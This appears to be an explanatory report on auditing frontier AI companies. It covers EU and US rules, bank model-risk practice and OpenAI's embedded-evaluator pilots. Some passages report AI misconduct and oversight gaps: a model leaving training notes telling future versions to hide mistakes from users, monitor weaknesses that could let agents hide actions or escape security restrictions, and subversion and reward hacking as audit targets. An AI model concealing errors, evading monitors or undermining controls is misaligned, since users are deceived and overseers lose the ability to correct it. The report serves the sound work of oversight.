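The Act specifies the contents of a log in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. That log must include the data that led to a match and identify the people who verified it. For a credit decision, the log only has to help people identify risks and monitor the system, so a lender could comply with a log that doesn't let investigators replay a refusal.

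The Act also requires human oversight. The supplier must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements come closer to premise 2 than anything in the banking guidance, but the overseers don't have to review how the system reached each decision.

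The EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, although Ben Green found that training did not reliably prevent it. The Act doesn't require deployers to measure how many faults their overseers catch. A lender could measure this by planting faults in the decisions its overseers review and counting how many they find.

Most suppliers assess their own compliance with these rules. Among the listed uses, only some biometric systems need approval from an outside body. National authorities can ask for documents and training data, and can demand source code if documents and tests are not enough. An authority could therefore get deeper access than most private auditors, but only if it decided that a system was worth the effort.

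### State laws on independent audits

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of identifying them. These reports will help officials investigate afterwards, but they can cover only harms that a developer has noticed.

In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. The usefulness of an annual audit depends on what the auditor examines. If a developer releases a new model every three months, findings about one model's behaviour will be out of date before the next audit. Findings about how the developer tests its models, controls access to them and responds to alarms should last longer.

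Two California bills from 2025 address AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI systems, and developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. This protection would encourage developers to seek outside review. But if they could choose the certifier, they would have an incentive to pick a lenient one, and the attorney general would have to notice when standards slipped. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register would make it easier to exclude bad auditors, but it wouldn't show whether a particular audit was good.

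### What companies keep on record

SR 26-2 describes keeping an inventory of models in use or under development as common practice for banks. A bank can then rank its models by how much depends on them, considering the size of the portfolio and the model's purpose. Listing an unimportant model and watching for changes may be enough, while a model that decides who gets a mortgage warrants a full validation. An inventory also shows which models share data or assumptions. If ten models rely on the same house price forecast, one mistake can affect all of them.

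A firm can have someone accountable for its AI without fully understanding the AI. In a 2024 survey of 118 financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 84% reported having an accountable person for their AI framework, but 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because it came from another company. The figures are self-reported and AI has changed a great deal since then, but buying a model from outside still makes it harder to check. The US regulators expect a bank to find out how a purchased model was designed and to compare its predictions with results, even though they warn that the seller may withhold the code, data or method.

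Decision records raise another problem. Suppose a loan officer approves an AI system's recommendation to refuse an applicant, and the bank later learns that the system had confused her with someone else. A log that contains only "refused, approved by officer 12" doesn't show whether the officer saw the wrong name and missed it, or saw only a score and a green button. Investigators would need to know:

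- which version of the system made the recommendation, and from what data
- what the officer's screen displayed, including any warning
- how long the officer spent on the case
- whether the officer changed anything, and why

With these records, the bank could tell whether to train the officer or redesign the screen. It could also count how often officers approve a refusal within a few seconds. A bank that reports "human review" of every refusal should know whether its staff had time to review each one, though a fast approval isn't necessarily wrong.

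### Promises of access inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to internal models, data and staff. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to bring in such evaluators with the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord includes outside assessment of their safety controls, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

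Outside assessors had previously seen much less. They often tested only a finished model shortly before its release, and sometimes they ran no tests. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes an assessment in which outside experts reviewed the company's methods and evidence, because running their own tests would probably not have revealed the worst cases. Such a review can only catch faults that show up in the material the company provides.

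Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor, may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that testing the final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

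A pilot at OpenAI that summer supports Apollo's case. METR and Redwood Research, which also investigated the Hugging Face attack, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers found several new weaknesses in three weeks. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents escape security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. Outsiders with black-box access would have had little chance of finding either weakness.

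The same pilot shows how much of an outside assessment can go unpublished. The two researchers worked under escort on devices that never left OpenAI's offices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently reveal what it had removed. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

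### What the four assessors were offered

More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. It lists the conditions they consider necessary for a credible assessment: independence from the company, several evaluators with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection against retaliation, and the same access as a highly privileged employee.

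Four days later, OpenAI set out its own ideas, naming four areas for assessment and seven principles, one of which would give it time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It also said it would let outsiders assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Time to fix a weakness is reasonable, since publishing it immediately would help attackers. It is less clear whether a company could use the delay to hold back findings that are merely embarrassing.

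The first agreements came in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. The team will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether a model's written reasoning could reveal it. These are realistic concerns. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had started leaving notes during training that told future versions to hide mistakes from users.

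METR's first assessment concerns OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will look for bad behaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed, using records of the run and copies of the model saved partway through (checkpoints). It will choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October.

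Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

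Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. This may make the models safer, but the work is closer to technical consulting than to an audit.

The published terms fall short of the Forum's conditions in several places:

| | What the Forum asks for | What the assessors got |
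|---|---|---|
| Scope | The systems, data and tools that senior staff use for similar work | Apollo: agreed claims, models and periods. METR: one training run at first. Transluce: selected tests and a handful of models |
| Contact with staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
| Redaction | For a limited time, and only to protect interests such as security and privacy | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information and Transluce to remove non-public information |
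| Access to the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce can take concerns to a board committee, which also gets its full report |

Some of the restrictions limit what the assessors can publish more than what they can learn. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which Apollo considers especially important to examine. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. For example, Apollo could report an engineer's remark that a monitor was switched off for a week if the logs showed the gap. If they didn't and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

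Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask for evidence to be removed because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do in the summer. Readers will therefore know when evidence is missing, though not what it was.

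### The argument over employee-like access

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so an employee who wanted to warn the assessors about their own manager would have good reason to stay silent.

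Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and ask the company to confirm things they learned informally.

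The disagreement grew in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said Meinke had misrepresented the access the company initially planned to give. According to Chen's account in Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), assessors have access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and Apollo can ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell how restrictive the limits are in practice.

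The evidence is clearer on whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Apollo describes its access as scoped. Neither has an obvious reason to understate what OpenAI gave it. Mowshowitz also thinks the terms don't meet Altman's commitment, but he welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

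Narrow access limits what an assessment can conclude, though the assessment still has some value. If Apollo examined one part of one model's training and found no incentive for subversion, that would be weak evidence about the rest of the model's training, and weaker evidence about the next model. Researchers at Nightingale predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. When a financial auditor reports this about a listed American company, the consequences for the company are serious, because accounts without an auditor's opinion don't meet the SEC's filing requirements. An AI company can still release its model if its assessor reaches no conclusion.

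Anthropic made the first pledge and should be judged the same way. Its evaluators would need to publish what they asked for and what they received, as Transluce has promised to do at OpenAI, before anyone could compare the two companies.

### Who pays and chooses the auditor

OpenAI chose its four assessors, and it can reject individual members of Transluce's staff on grounds of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Companies have a legitimate interest in screening people who will see their secrets, and CNA notes their concern that evaluators could take confidential information to rivals. But a company that can reject both organisations and individuals can also avoid those most likely to find fault.

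Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI for the broader access it hopes to get in 2027. METR's investigators admitted that a similar concern had influenced the wording of their report on Hugging Face. Goodfire has closer commercial ties to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's current role looks like contract work.

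An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these incentives matter. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

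A regulator could assign AI auditors at random in the same way, and fund them with a levy on developers. But the Gujarat researchers could check an auditor's work by measuring the same chimney again, and no instrument measures whether a model would subvert its developers. Only a few organisations have the skills to investigate this, and they specialise in different things, so random assignment might send the wrong expert. It would be easier for a regulator to copy the practice of repeating some of the work. A second team could search the same transcripts, or plant known examples of bad behaviour in them to see whether the first team finds those examples.

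Financial auditing offers a compromise. Companies in the United States still pay their auditors, but the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires a committee of independent directors to hire them and bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could hire the company's auditors, since it is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and already hears Transluce's complaints. A similar ban on consulting would prevent an assessor with a role like Goodfire's from auditing OpenAI, though OpenAI could still employ it to improve its models.

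### Grades of assurance and people to read the reports

Besides full audits, accountants carry out less thorough reviews that give limited assurance, reporting only that they saw nothing to suggest a serious error. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues apply this idea of different levels of assurance to AI developers. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a short audit of a system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

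Grades would help readers compare a six-week pilot with a year of unrestricted investigation, when a company might call either one an independent assessment. The pilots at OpenAI would be graded near the bottom, however good the assessors are. Readers may mistake the grade, which measures how thoroughly the auditor investigated, for a rating of the model's safety. An auditor could investigate at the highest level and find that a model was dangerous, so a report should give the level of assurance and the conclusion separately.

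Someone also has to act on the conclusion. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI's board committee receives the unredacted report, and the terms mention no public authority as a recipient. A regulator who reads the published version will have only the evidence available to the public.

Even with the full reports, public bodies would need people who could judge them. Reading the 61 pages from METR and Redwood takes an afternoon, but deciding whether the weaknesses matter, and whether OpenAI has fixed them, requires someone with the skill to have found them. Apollo's six staff will spend a combined 24 months of work on one company. An authority doing similar work at five companies a year would need ten full-time staff, who could earn much more at the companies they were inspecting.

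Some governments have started to hire staff to oversee AI. The UK AI Security Institute employs its own researchers, and the European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. But enforcement of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems falls largely to national authorities, and many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming theirs. Examiners from American bank regulators regularly visit large banks, but they currently have no guidance on models that covers AI agents.

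Courts can compel evidence that assessors have to request. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he described as 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal messages and question employees under oath, including those whom OpenAI has not authorised to speak to Apollo. But a lawsuit addresses harm that has already happened, and the state's lawyers will need their own experts to understand the evidence.
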